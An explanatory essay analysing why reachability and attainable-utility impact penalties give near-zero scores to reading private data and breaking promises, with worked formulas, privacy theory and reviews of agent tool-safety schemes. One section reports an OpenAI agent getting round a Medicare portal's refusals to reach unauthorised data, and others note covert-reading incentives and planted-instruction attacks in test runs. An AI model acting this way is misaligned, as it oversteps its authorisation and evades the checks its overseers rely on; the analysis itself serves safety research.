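# Why reachability and attainable-utility penalties barely register broken promises, privacy breaches and small lies

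## How the two penalties are computed, and which wrongs are in question

An impact measure scores how much an agent's action changes the world, so that a designer can subtract the score from the agent's reward. This is useful because a reward function specifies the task but rarely specifies everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room gains nothing by avoiding a vase in its path. Two of the main impact measures are relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP). RR measures the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. AUP penalizes any change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Both usually compare the agent's situation with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

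Suppose one agent breaks a vase, and another opens a private file, reads it and closes it. Both penalties are large for breaking the vase but zero or close to zero for reading the file, although reading it is clearly also wrong, and possibly worse.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced RR in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced AUP in *Conservative Agency* (2019), which presents RR as a special case of AUP.

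### The model behind both formulas

Both penalties assume a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the past matters only if the present state includes some trace of it. A state is the description of the world that the agent's model uses, and anything missing from that description cannot affect the penalty.

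The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step, and Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

An impact penalty then enters the reward like this:

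total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, and d measures how far s departs from s′. The number β sets how much the penalty weighs against the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that most proposals in the literature have this form. A good β makes the penalty outweigh the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but still lets the agent break eggs when the task is to make an omelette. Because β only multiplies d, no β, however large, will deter an act for which d is zero.

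### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but using it penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose moving hands would count against the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' toy worlds, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry human, who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible and makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent penalised for every departure from that state has a reason to take the dish away, which researchers call interference.

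The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state that would have held by now had the agent done nothing since the beginning. The human eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline creates a new problem. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent is now penalized at every step that the vase stays whole. Once it has the reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

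Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its last action. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent acts, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. The penalty for doing nothing is also always zero.

The stepwise inaction baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, its fall is already part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent's model simulates a run of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two futures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, who designed RR, show a remaining problem in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). In their example,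 an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not cancel that penalty. The paper changes their earlier advice and recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode.

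Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, and the available baselines permit both or neither. They also point out that doing nothing is not always harmless, since a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in 2018 that if the default outcome is a crash, an agent that spills coffee in the car is not penalized for the spill. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nevertheless adopts the stepwise version for a newer side-effect penalty, for much the same reasons that Turner and colleagues gave.

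### Relative reachability

The RR score of a state s against a baseline s′ is

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over every state x in the model and is divided by |S|, the number of states, so the penalty is an average. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It equals the expected value of γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for reaching x takes from s. The discount factor γᵣ applies only to reachability. If γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.9³ = 0.729. If γᵣ = 1, distance has no effect, and in a deterministic world R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The "max" keeps each loss of reachability and replaces each gain with zero.

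Averaging over all states makes the score sensitive to the size of the damage. A cruder measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Any irreversible act scores the maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

A broken vase is a useful point of comparison. Suppose the model has two features, a vase that is intact or broken and a lamp that is on or off, giving four states. The agent can switch the lamp freely and can break the vase, but nobody can mend it. At the start the vase is intact and the lamp is on. With γᵣ = 1, the no-op leaves all four states reachable. If the agent breaks the vase, the reachability of the two states with an intact vase falls from 1 to 0 and that of the other two stays at 1, so RR is 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent switches the lamp off instead, it can switch it on again, so all four states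 remain reachable and RR is 0.

Breaking the vase would still score 0.5 if the model had a hundred more lamps, because half of all the states would still contain an intact vase.

With γᵣ = 0.9, switching the lamp does incur a penalty, since the agent needs a step to switch it back. The penalty is (1 − 0.81)/4 = 0.0475 for the lamp and (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 for the vase, ten times as much. Krakovna and colleagues do the same calculation for the first of two vases and get the same results, 1/2 without the discount and (1 + γᵣ)/4 with it.

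### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Each is a stand-in goal that the agent does not pursue and that serves only to measure changes in what it could achieve. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then acted to maximize that reward. Qᵢ(s, no-op) is the same quantity with a no-op as the first action, which builds the stepwise baseline into the formula. The vertical bars denote absolute value, and the sum runs over all the auxiliary functions.

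Auxiliary rewards can be in any units, so Turner and colleagues divide by a scale:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward, and λ has the same role as β above. This scale requires positive auxiliary rewards. With it, the ratio is 1 when an action leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, as happens when the episode ends. A designer may instead use the penalty of some mild action as the scale.

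The vase example uses γ = 0.9 and two auxiliary functions. One gives a reward of 1 for each step the vase is intact, and the other gives a reward of 1 for each step it is broken. The vase is intact during the step in which the agent acts.

| Auxiliary reward | Q if the agent breaks the vase | Q after a no-op | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step while intact | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 per step while broken | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
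| Sum | | 18.1 | 9.9 |

Under the "intact" goal, doing nothing lets the agent collect 1 per step for ever, worth 10, while breaking the vase leaves it with only the present step's 1. Under the "broken" goal, breaking the vase now brings in 1 per step from the next step on, worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Doing nothing first and breaking the vase a step later delays those rewards by one step, so they are worth 8.1. The penalty is 9.9 and the scale is 18.1, so the ratio is 0.55. At λ = 0.67, the default that Turner and colleagues used, breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by about 0.37, compared with the reward of 1 for reaching the goal in most of their test worlds.

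The lamp scores 0 because neither auxiliary function depends on it. If we add a third that gives a reward of 1 per step while the lamp is on, switching the lamp off has a raw penalty of 0.9. Dividing by the scale, which has grown to 28.1, gives a score of about 0.03, while the vase's score falls to 0.35. AUP scores therefore depend on which auxiliary functions the designer supplies, and comparing the scores of two acts is meaningful only if the set stays fixed.

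The 0.9 in the vase's penalty of 9.9 comes from a gain, because breaking the vase left the agent slightly better able to pursue the "broken" goal. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, whereas RR penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value because an agent about to be switched off can usually do more for every goal if it disables the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues accept this reasoning but see a drawback, since penalizing gains also hampers an agent that would change things for the better.

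Both formulas use the agent's own reachability and value. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that AUP protects as the agent's options. The formulas count what the vase's owner can still do only to the extent that the agent could do it too.

### What the original experiments tested

Both teams tested their measures in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi belt, the vase on its belt, and a box that the agent can push aside or get permanently stuck in a corner. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and tuned β separately for each.

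In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty mostly behaved well, but adding RR with the starting-state baseline made it take the dish off the belt. In the vase world, which was designed to reveal offsetting, RR with the inaction baseline and a discount led the agent to offset. In the box world, the unreachability measure failed with every baseline, while RR and the attainable-utility measure came close to the best possible result with all of them. Across the three worlds, RR and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline were among the best combinations.

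Turner and colleagues ran five worlds of their own, borrowing several from earlier work, and gave their version of RR an inaction baseline.

| Side effect to avoid | AUP | RR, as Turner and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | avoided | avoided |
| Bumping into a pacing human | avoided | avoided |
| Disabling an off-switch | avoided | not avoided |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | avoided | not avoided |
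| Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | avoided | avoided |

They attributed RR's two failures to the inaction baseline and the losses-only rule, and expected RR to pass all five worlds with AUP's design choices. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer one measure to the other. The more surprising result was that random auxiliary functions produced cautious behaviour without anyone having to tell the agent that crates or humans mattered. The default was thirty functions, but as few as five were enough.

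That robustness is real, but it concerns objects and where they are. The agent in Turner and colleagues' worlds could move up, down, left or right, or take the no-op, but it could not say anything. The pacing human was an obstacle that disappeared on contact, and no world in either paper contained a promise, a secret or a statement. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that AUP was later applied to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. Those environments, too, consist of cells and patterns. The successes are therefore no evidence either way about how the penalties treat a lie. Krakovna and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They wrote that their approach was not a complete solution and that there might be bad incentives they had not considered.

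Agents built on language models read files and send messages. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects by testing what the agents do in evaluations, and less often by using a penalty during training.

### Norms and informational wrongs

A norm is a shared rule about what may, must or must not be done, and people treat breaking it as wrong. This definition follows common usage. Setman and Kelly (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe norms as social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and the rule against breaking promises is one of their first examples. A norm need not appear in any law. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, treat it as a standard by which people approve or disapprove, and distinguish it from a statistical average of behaviour. If half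 the staff in an office read each other's mail, the rule against doing so can still stand.

An informational wrong is an act that is wrong because of what is promised, learned or said, rather than because of a physical change. Privacy is the clearest example. *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* uses the term "access-based" for accounts on which a person loses privacy when someone else comes to know sensitive things about them. On these accounts, the loss is a change in what someone knows, so reading a private letter can cause it even if the letter is left exactly where it was.

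Informational wrongs can have physical results. If an agent promises to feed a dog and does not, the dog may starve, and an impact measure may well register its death. But the measure would score that death the same if nobody had promised anything. To test whether a penalty detects the broken promise itself, we have to hold the physical outcome fixed and vary only the promise. The clearest cases are those where the wrong causes no further damage.

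Three such cases are in question. In the first, an agent with access to a shared drive opens a colleague's private letter, reads it, closes it and does nothing with the information. Van den Hoven observes in *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data* that all countries and cultures have restricted access to some kinds of personal data, whether by etiquette, custom, technology or law. In the second, an agent promises someone that it will do something by a certain time and doesn't do it. In the third, an agent tells a small lie by saying that it has checked a figure when it has not, though the figure happens to be right. After each of these acts, the agent can still reach nearly every state and pursue nearly every goal that it could have if it had behaved properly, so the scores are far below the vase's 0.5 and 0.55.

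## Scoring the reading of private data

Suppose the agent that reads a colleague's private letter on a shared drive has a world model that includes the contents and location of every file on the drive, but nothing about what the agent has learned. In that model, reading the letter and doing nothing lead to the same next state, so both penalties are exactly 0.

### Why the score is exactly zero

RR compares s, the state after the agent reads the data, with s′, the state after the no-op. If they are the same state, every state x is equally easy to reach from both, so R(s′; x) − R(s; x) is always 0. The average is therefore 0, whatever the discount and however many states the model has. An inaction rollout doesn't change this, because two runs of no-ops from the same state have the same future. If the world involves chance, the result still holds as long as reading and the no-op give each next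 state the same probability.

For AUP, it helps to split the value of an action into what the agent collects now and what it can collect later:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s) + γ × E[Vᵢ(next state)]

Vᵢ is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i from the next state onwards, and E is the average over the possible next states. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the state, the first term is the same for reading as for the no-op. The second term is also the same, because both actions lead to the same next state. So Qᵢ(s, read) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) = 0 for every i, and the sum is 0.

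The proof holds for every λ and every set of state-based auxiliary functions, so a designer can't fix the score by adding more such functions. It also covers the version of RR that Turner and colleagues ran in their experiments, because that version is an AUP penalty with one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

There is one exception. The definition that Turner and colleagues give allows auxiliary rewards to depend on the action as well as the state, although they drew the random rewards in their experiments over states alone. With action-dependent rewards, an act that leaves the same next state as the no-op has this penalty:

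Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Rᵢ(s, a) − Rᵢ(s, no-op) |

A designer could use this by adding a function that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent doesn't open a private file. With γ = 0.9, the no-op is worth 10 under that function. Reading the letter loses the current step's reward and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the penalty is 1. But to write the function, the designer must know which files are private and have decided that opening them is wrong. The function is therefore a norm check inside an impact measure, and AUP's scaling weakens it. If the set contains 29 other functions, each worth 10, the penalty is divided by 300 and the score is 0.003.

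Random action-dependent rewards don't help either. If every function assigns each pair of state and action a random number between 0 and 1, the rewards for reading and for the no-op differ by 1/3 on average, but so do the rewards for opening the canteen menu and for the no-op. With thirty functions and the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, reading the data and opening the menu both score between about 0.001 and 0.003.

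Real file systems often leave some trace of a read, such as a log entry. Suppose the state consists of the vase and a log that the agent can't edit. Reading the letter adds a permanent entry, which puts half the states out of reach, so RR is 0.5. But opening the canteen menu also adds an entry, so it gets the same score. If the agent finds a way to read the letter without triggering the log, the score is 0 again, so the penalty would give the agent a reason to read covertly.

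### Putting the agent's memory into the state

The obvious fix is to include what the agent knows in the state. For example, a model could have four states, depending on whether a vase is intact or broken and whether the agent has read a letter. The agent can read the letter but can't forget it, just as it can break the vase but can't mend it.

At the start the vase is intact and the letter is unread, and all four states are still reachable after a no-op. Once the agent reads the letter, it can never return to the two states in which the letter is unread, so the RR penalty is 2/4 = 0.5 without a discount and (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 with γᵣ = 0.9. Breaking the vase gives the same two penalties.

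If the letter were a public notice about the canteen's opening hours, reading it would also score 0.5, because the agent can't forget the notice either. RR penalizes the agent for permanently losing the option of being ignorant, which happens with every fact it learns for good, whether or not the fact is private.

The score also depends on what the agent has already read. Suppose the model has a separate "read" feature for each of many documents. Reading the first document puts half of all states out of reach and scores 0.5. The second removes half of the remaining states and scores 0.25, and the third scores 0.125. After the agent has read ten public notices, only 1/1,024 of the states are still reachable. Reading the private letter or breaking the vase would then remove half of those and score about 0.0005. Adding memory to the state can therefore weaken the penalty for the physical damage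 that RR was designed to catch, and recording the agent's whole history would weaken it further.

This assumes that the agent never forgets what it reads. A software agent may be able to delete its notes, or its operator may clear its memory between tasks. If the agent can erase in one step what it has read, reading becomes as reversible as switching a lamp, and scores 0 without a discount and 0.0475 with γᵣ = 0.9. The colleague may well be relieved that the agent has forgotten the letter, but it still read the letter without her consent.

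### What AUP makes of useful information

The AUP calculation needs a further change to the model. In a Markov decision process the agent observes the complete state, so if the letter's contents are part of the state, the agent already knows them and learns nothing by reading them. To represent learning, we need partial observability, in which the agent sees only part of the state and holds beliefs about the rest. The Q-values then depend on those beliefs.

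This is an extension of AUP that the experiments in *Conservative Agency* did not cover. Turner and colleagues only speculate that, in partially observable environments, a small sample of somewhat task-relevant auxiliary functions would make an agent conservative. The numbers below come from applying the formula unchanged.

Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals, each of which is to open a different locked door. For every door the agent has narrowed the code down to two possibilities and has one try, so each goal is worth 0.5 after a no-op. (I leave out the discount for now.)

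The colleague's letter happens to mention one of the codes, and she will lock the drive one step from now, so this is the agent's only chance to read it. Reading raises one goal from 0.5 to 1 and leaves the other 29 alone:

Penalty = 0.5

Scale = 30 × 0.5 = 15

Penalty / Scale = 0.5 / 15 = 0.033

At λ = 0.67, reading the letter lowers the agent's reward by 0.022, compared with 0.37 for breaking the vase. With a discount factor of 0.996, reaching a goal worth 1 about six steps sooner would offset the penalty for reading the letter.

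Suppose the file is instead a medical record containing a colleague's diagnosis. It contains no door codes, so all 30 goals stay at 0.5 and the score is 0. Most people would think reading it a worse intrusion than reading the private letter. A public sheet listing three of the codes would score 1.5/15 = 0.1, three times the letter's score.

AUP can therefore penalize an agent for reading data. If the agent reads a file with a master password that opens all 30 doors, the penalty is 15 and the ratio is 1, higher than the vase's 0.55. AUP is meant to discourage this kind of gain in power, so a designer should welcome the penalty. But the ratio is also 1 if the building manager wrote down the password for the agent and asked it to read the note. The formula measures how useful the data are to the agent and has no term for whether the agent was entitled to them.

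Even the score of 0.033 depends on the letter being available only once. An agent with standing access to the drive could do nothing now, read the letter on the next step and then open the door. With γ = 0.996, the goal is worth 0.996 if the agent reads now and 0.992 if it waits a step. The difference is 0.004, and the score falls to about 0.0003. An agent that can open the letter at any time could already do nearly everything the letter makes possible, so reading it changes little. Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness for an agent that disables its off-switch. The one-step comparison gives too small a penalty when the agent could get the same gain on the next step. Their remedy is a rollout, which makes the comparison after a longer run of no-ops, but this changes little here if the letter is still on the drive at the end.

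Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. λ would have to be about 11 for the one-chance letter to incur as large a penalty as the vase did. Turner and colleagues found that with λ above 1, their agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal, because the penalty for ending the episode is λ, which is more than the goal's reward of 1.

A version of AUP that counted only losses would do even worse, because it would score all reading at 0. Free information never lowers what an ideal agent can expect to achieve, since the agent can ignore it. Reading therefore either raises that expectation or leaves it unchanged.

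### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed an account of privacy that brings out what both scores leave out. She calls it contextual integrity, and set it out in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On this account, privacy is a matter of information flowing appropriately, and what is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, such as medicine, friendship or work. To describe a flow, we have to specify five things:

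- the sender, from whom the information comes
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information
- the terms of transmission, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "because the law requires it"

Changing any one of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. It is acceptable for a patient to tell her doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient and the terms are different. In the case of the letter, the information passes from the colleague to the agent, but the colleague stored it on terms that didn't include the agent reading it.

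The table applies this to a single blood-test result. It assumes that the state consists only of the agent's memory and the vase, and that the result doesn't help with any of the auxiliary goals.

| Who reads the result, and on what terms | Appropriate flow? | RR | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's agent, to prepare the patient's appointment | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| An insurer's agent, with the patient's consent | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
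| An insurer's agent, without consent | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| An office agent that came across it while tidying a drive | No | 0.5 | 0 |

Neither formula has an input for consent or for the agent's role, so no choice of discount, baseline or λ would give the rows different penalties. A designer could add consent to the state, but the penalty would still compare only what the agent can reach or attain, with no rule connecting consent to the reading.

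Contextual integrity has its own difficulty, since someone has to know the norms. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people in Korea who share an account for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, where each user can often see the others' conversations. They surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36. They coded 91 statements about norms from the survey, and 57 of these concerned privacy, such as not reading other people's chats. Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted looking at other people's chats.

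People can break a rule often and still regard it as a rule, so the study doesn't show that there was no norm. One interviewee described looking as uncomfortable and almost voyeuristic. But the study does show that the rule can be hard to determine. In one married couple who shared an account, one partner told the interviewers it was fine to look at each other's chats, while the other insisted on privacy even between spouses. A system that had to judge whether one of them may read the other's chats would reach a different answer depending on whose view it used. The sample is exploratory, since the researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and university communities, and the study concerns people, not AI agents.

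Song and colleagues also explain why snooping was so common. Viewing a conversation often left no log and sent no notification, so the other users couldn't tell that it had happened. RR and AUP score reading at 0 under these conditions. Checking for violations was also awkward, because a user might have to look at the protected chats to find out whether others were following the rule.

Some users responded by changing what they wrote or deleting sensitive questions. This harms them, and it can happen even if no reader ever uses the data. But RR and AUP don't count harm to the person whose data might be read, because they count only the options of the agent that does the reading.

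### Reading and passing on

So far the agent has read the letter and done nothing else. If it then sends the letter to someone else, it does a further wrong, which is permanent in a different way. The agent can't make the recipient forget the letter, even if it can delete its own copy and clear its own memory.

RR can register this difference if the state includes what other people know. Suppose the features are the vase and whether an outsider knows the contents of the letter. Once the agent has told the outsider, it can never return to the two states in which the outsider doesn't know, so RR is 0.5. An agent that can wipe its own memory would score 0 for reading the letter and 0.5 for sending it on, which at least puts the two in the right order. But telling the outsider when the canteen opens would also score 0.5. Disclosure is serious partly because it can't be undone, but the same is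 true of most of what people tell each other, which does no harm.

### Read-only labels in tools for software agents

The same gap appears in recent safety methods for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose Reversibility Classes, which sort tool calls by whether the agent could undo them. They cite RR as a precedent, but they label each tool with a class instead of computing reachability, and add rules that can change the class based on the details of the call.

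Their November 2026 preprint covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No change to anything outside the agent | Act without asking | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | 18 |
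| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it or make up for it | Never act without approval | 115 |

Developers mark many tools with a hint that they are read-only. If an operator trusts these hints and the registry has no entry for a read-only tool, the scheme puts it in R0, where the suggested policy is to act without asking. Opening a private letter is therefore classed with opening the canteen menu. As in the zero result, the reasoning is that nothing outside the agent has changed, so there is nothing to undo.

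The labels can also be misleading. Of the 292 tools with a read-only hint that the preprint could compare, the registry lists 280 in R0 but 10 in R4. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for a query, may still change something, depending on the functions it calls and how the server behaves.

The scheme handles passing information on much better. If an agent deliberately sends content to outsiders, the call belongs in R4 even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, because neither deletion nor a backup can undo what the recipients have learned. An operator may lower the class of some other actions, for example by saving a copy of a file before the agent edits it, but not the class of a disclosure.

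Under another rule, once an agent has read data during a session, the software treats any later call that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved every possible destination in advance. Suppose an agent reads the private letter and then emails an outside caterer. The reading passes as R0, but the email becomes R4 and needs approval, because it might contain something from the letter. The email would also need approval if the agent had read only the canteen menu. The rule guards against leaks without requiring the software to judge which data are private, but it never restricts the reading itself.

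Waghmare and Sufi tested the session rule on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two existing sets of agent tests. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions to make the agent misbehave. They could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 successful cases. The session rule would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have stopped 18. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the session rule would have required only nine more approvals than the simpler rule, 1,904 instead of 1,895.

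The 11 additional attacks count only if a web page request is treated as a way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such requests as ordinary reading, the count fell back to 18. They only replayed recordings, so they could not see what the agent would have done after a refusal. The number of additional approvals was small, but it may not stay small for an agent that researches on the web all day, since each page request after the first could need approval.

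The class labels are also drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with the help of an AI system and rated 148. He agreed with the registry on 75, rated 67 higher and rated 6 lower. The preprint doesn't present this as an independent check or claim that the scheme reduces harm in real use. It also states that reversibility is no substitute for authorization, so the low class for reading doesn't mean that the agent may read anything. The danger is that an operator might take R0 to mean "harmless", though the software's default for R0 is to leave the operator's existing permissions in force.

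Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *POLAR*, with the same limit. Before an agent changes anything, their system searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change and scores the sequence by its weakest step. The version they tested blocks the change if the score is below 0.8. But the system checks only calls that change something, so an agent that just reads never triggers it. Kang and colleagues state that the score measures whether the agent can recover from an action, not whether the user authorized it.

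### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reuters described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail as *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines and medical care. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

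The portal gives the public access to aggregate figures. It refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way round the refusals. OpenAI later told the government by email that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

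The data the agent read was apparently not personal. OpenAI described it as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government also believes the agent accessed no personal data. The evidence therefore supports a case of unauthorized access, in which the wrong was getting past a refusal. It does not support a breach of anyone's personal privacy because, in the terms of contextual integrity, the data had no identifiable person as its subject.

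In September, Albanese said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI's published account didn't confirm this and that investigators were still looking into it. A report by Information Age from 1 December largely settles whether the agent wrote any files. It quotes an email from 10 September, two weeks before Albanese spoke publicly, in which OpenAI said that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had deleted data or kept a way back in. The email doesn't establish that the agent wrote anything beyond the test file.

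If the model of the server leaves out what the agent knows, reading the statistics and the file names scores 0 on both formulas because it leaves the server unchanged. Creating the test file does change the server, but RR without a discount is still 0 if the agent could delete the file. If it couldn't, the penalty would be for a small leftover file, and it would be the same if an administrator had invited the agent to create one. With the agent's knowledge included in the model, AUP would give reading the statistics a positive score if they helped with an auxiliary goal, but reading the public figures on the same portal could score just as high. The refusal that Albanese complained about doesn't affect any of these scores.

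Reversibility Classes might have done better, but only because of the session rule. The registry puts its web-fetching tool in R0, so if the agent had used such a tool, its first request would have passed as reading. Once the agent had read some data, the session rule would have required approval for a request to the portal, unless the operator had already approved that destination. An operator might well have approved it for a task about Medicare spending.

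Existing law would not necessarily have supplied the missing rule either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* is an aggregator's account, so it is weaker evidence than the documents above. It reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of its review. They include requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

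## Scoring a broken promise

Suppose an agent promises to send a colleague a report by five o'clock. At five it does nothing, and she never gets the report. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the reachability and attainable-utility penalties for this breach are both exactly 0. Both would have been well above 0 if the agent had kept its promise.

### What a promise changes

A promise gives another person a claim to an act that would otherwise be optional. If an agent promises to send someone a report, it owes that person the report unless they release it from the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts this duty, which people take on voluntarily and owe only to the person they promised, with the duty not to harm people, which we owe to everyone whether we like it or not. The entry quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that the recipient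 of a promise gains temporary authority over what the promiser does in that matter. Philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from, but scoring a broken promise requires only the definition.

So nobody can tell from an act alone whether it breaks a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models six games, including one in which diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Every player has a publicly announced choice and then chooses in private. A model breaks its promise if its choice differs from its announcement. Ordering the expensive meal is therefore a breach if the model's announcement was "cheap" but not if it was "expensive", although the meal costs the same either way.

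The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters assigned those announcements, whereas a promise is made voluntarily. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break announcements they chose themselves, but left testing this for later work.

If the agent's model describes the vase and the report but no promises, an agent that owes the report is in the same state as one that was never asked for it, or one that the colleague has released from the promise. All three get the same score for the same action. A designer could record promises in the state, though this raises other problems, and the score would still be 0 for a promise broken by doing nothing.

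### Why doing nothing always scores zero

AUP compares the agent's action with the no-op. If the agent breaks its promise by taking the no-op, the formula compares the no-op with itself:

Penalty(s, no-op) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, no-op) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) | = 0

Relative reachability (RR) also gives a score of 0, with or without an inaction rollout, because the actual state and the baseline state are the same. Turner and colleagues count this score as an advantage of the stepwise baseline, and it is an advantage for a robot near a vase.

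This result is stronger than the one for reading a private letter. In the letter case, adding the agent's memory to the state raised RR from 0 to 0.5, and auxiliary rewards that depended on the action could also produce a penalty. Neither change affects the score for the broken promise. Even if the state included the promise, the colleague's trust and a permanent log of missed deadlines, the score would still be 0, because these features change in the same way on both sides of the comparison.

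An agent that is busy with something else also benefits from this. Suppose it spends the last minute before five tidying a folder. The report goes unsent whether the agent tidies or does nothing, so the penalty covers only the changes to the folder.

Chatbots break promises this way. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" when they won't run again until the user writes. The no-op amounts to being switched off for a step, so a chatbot that isn't running when the reminder is due is taking the no-op, and its penalty is 0.

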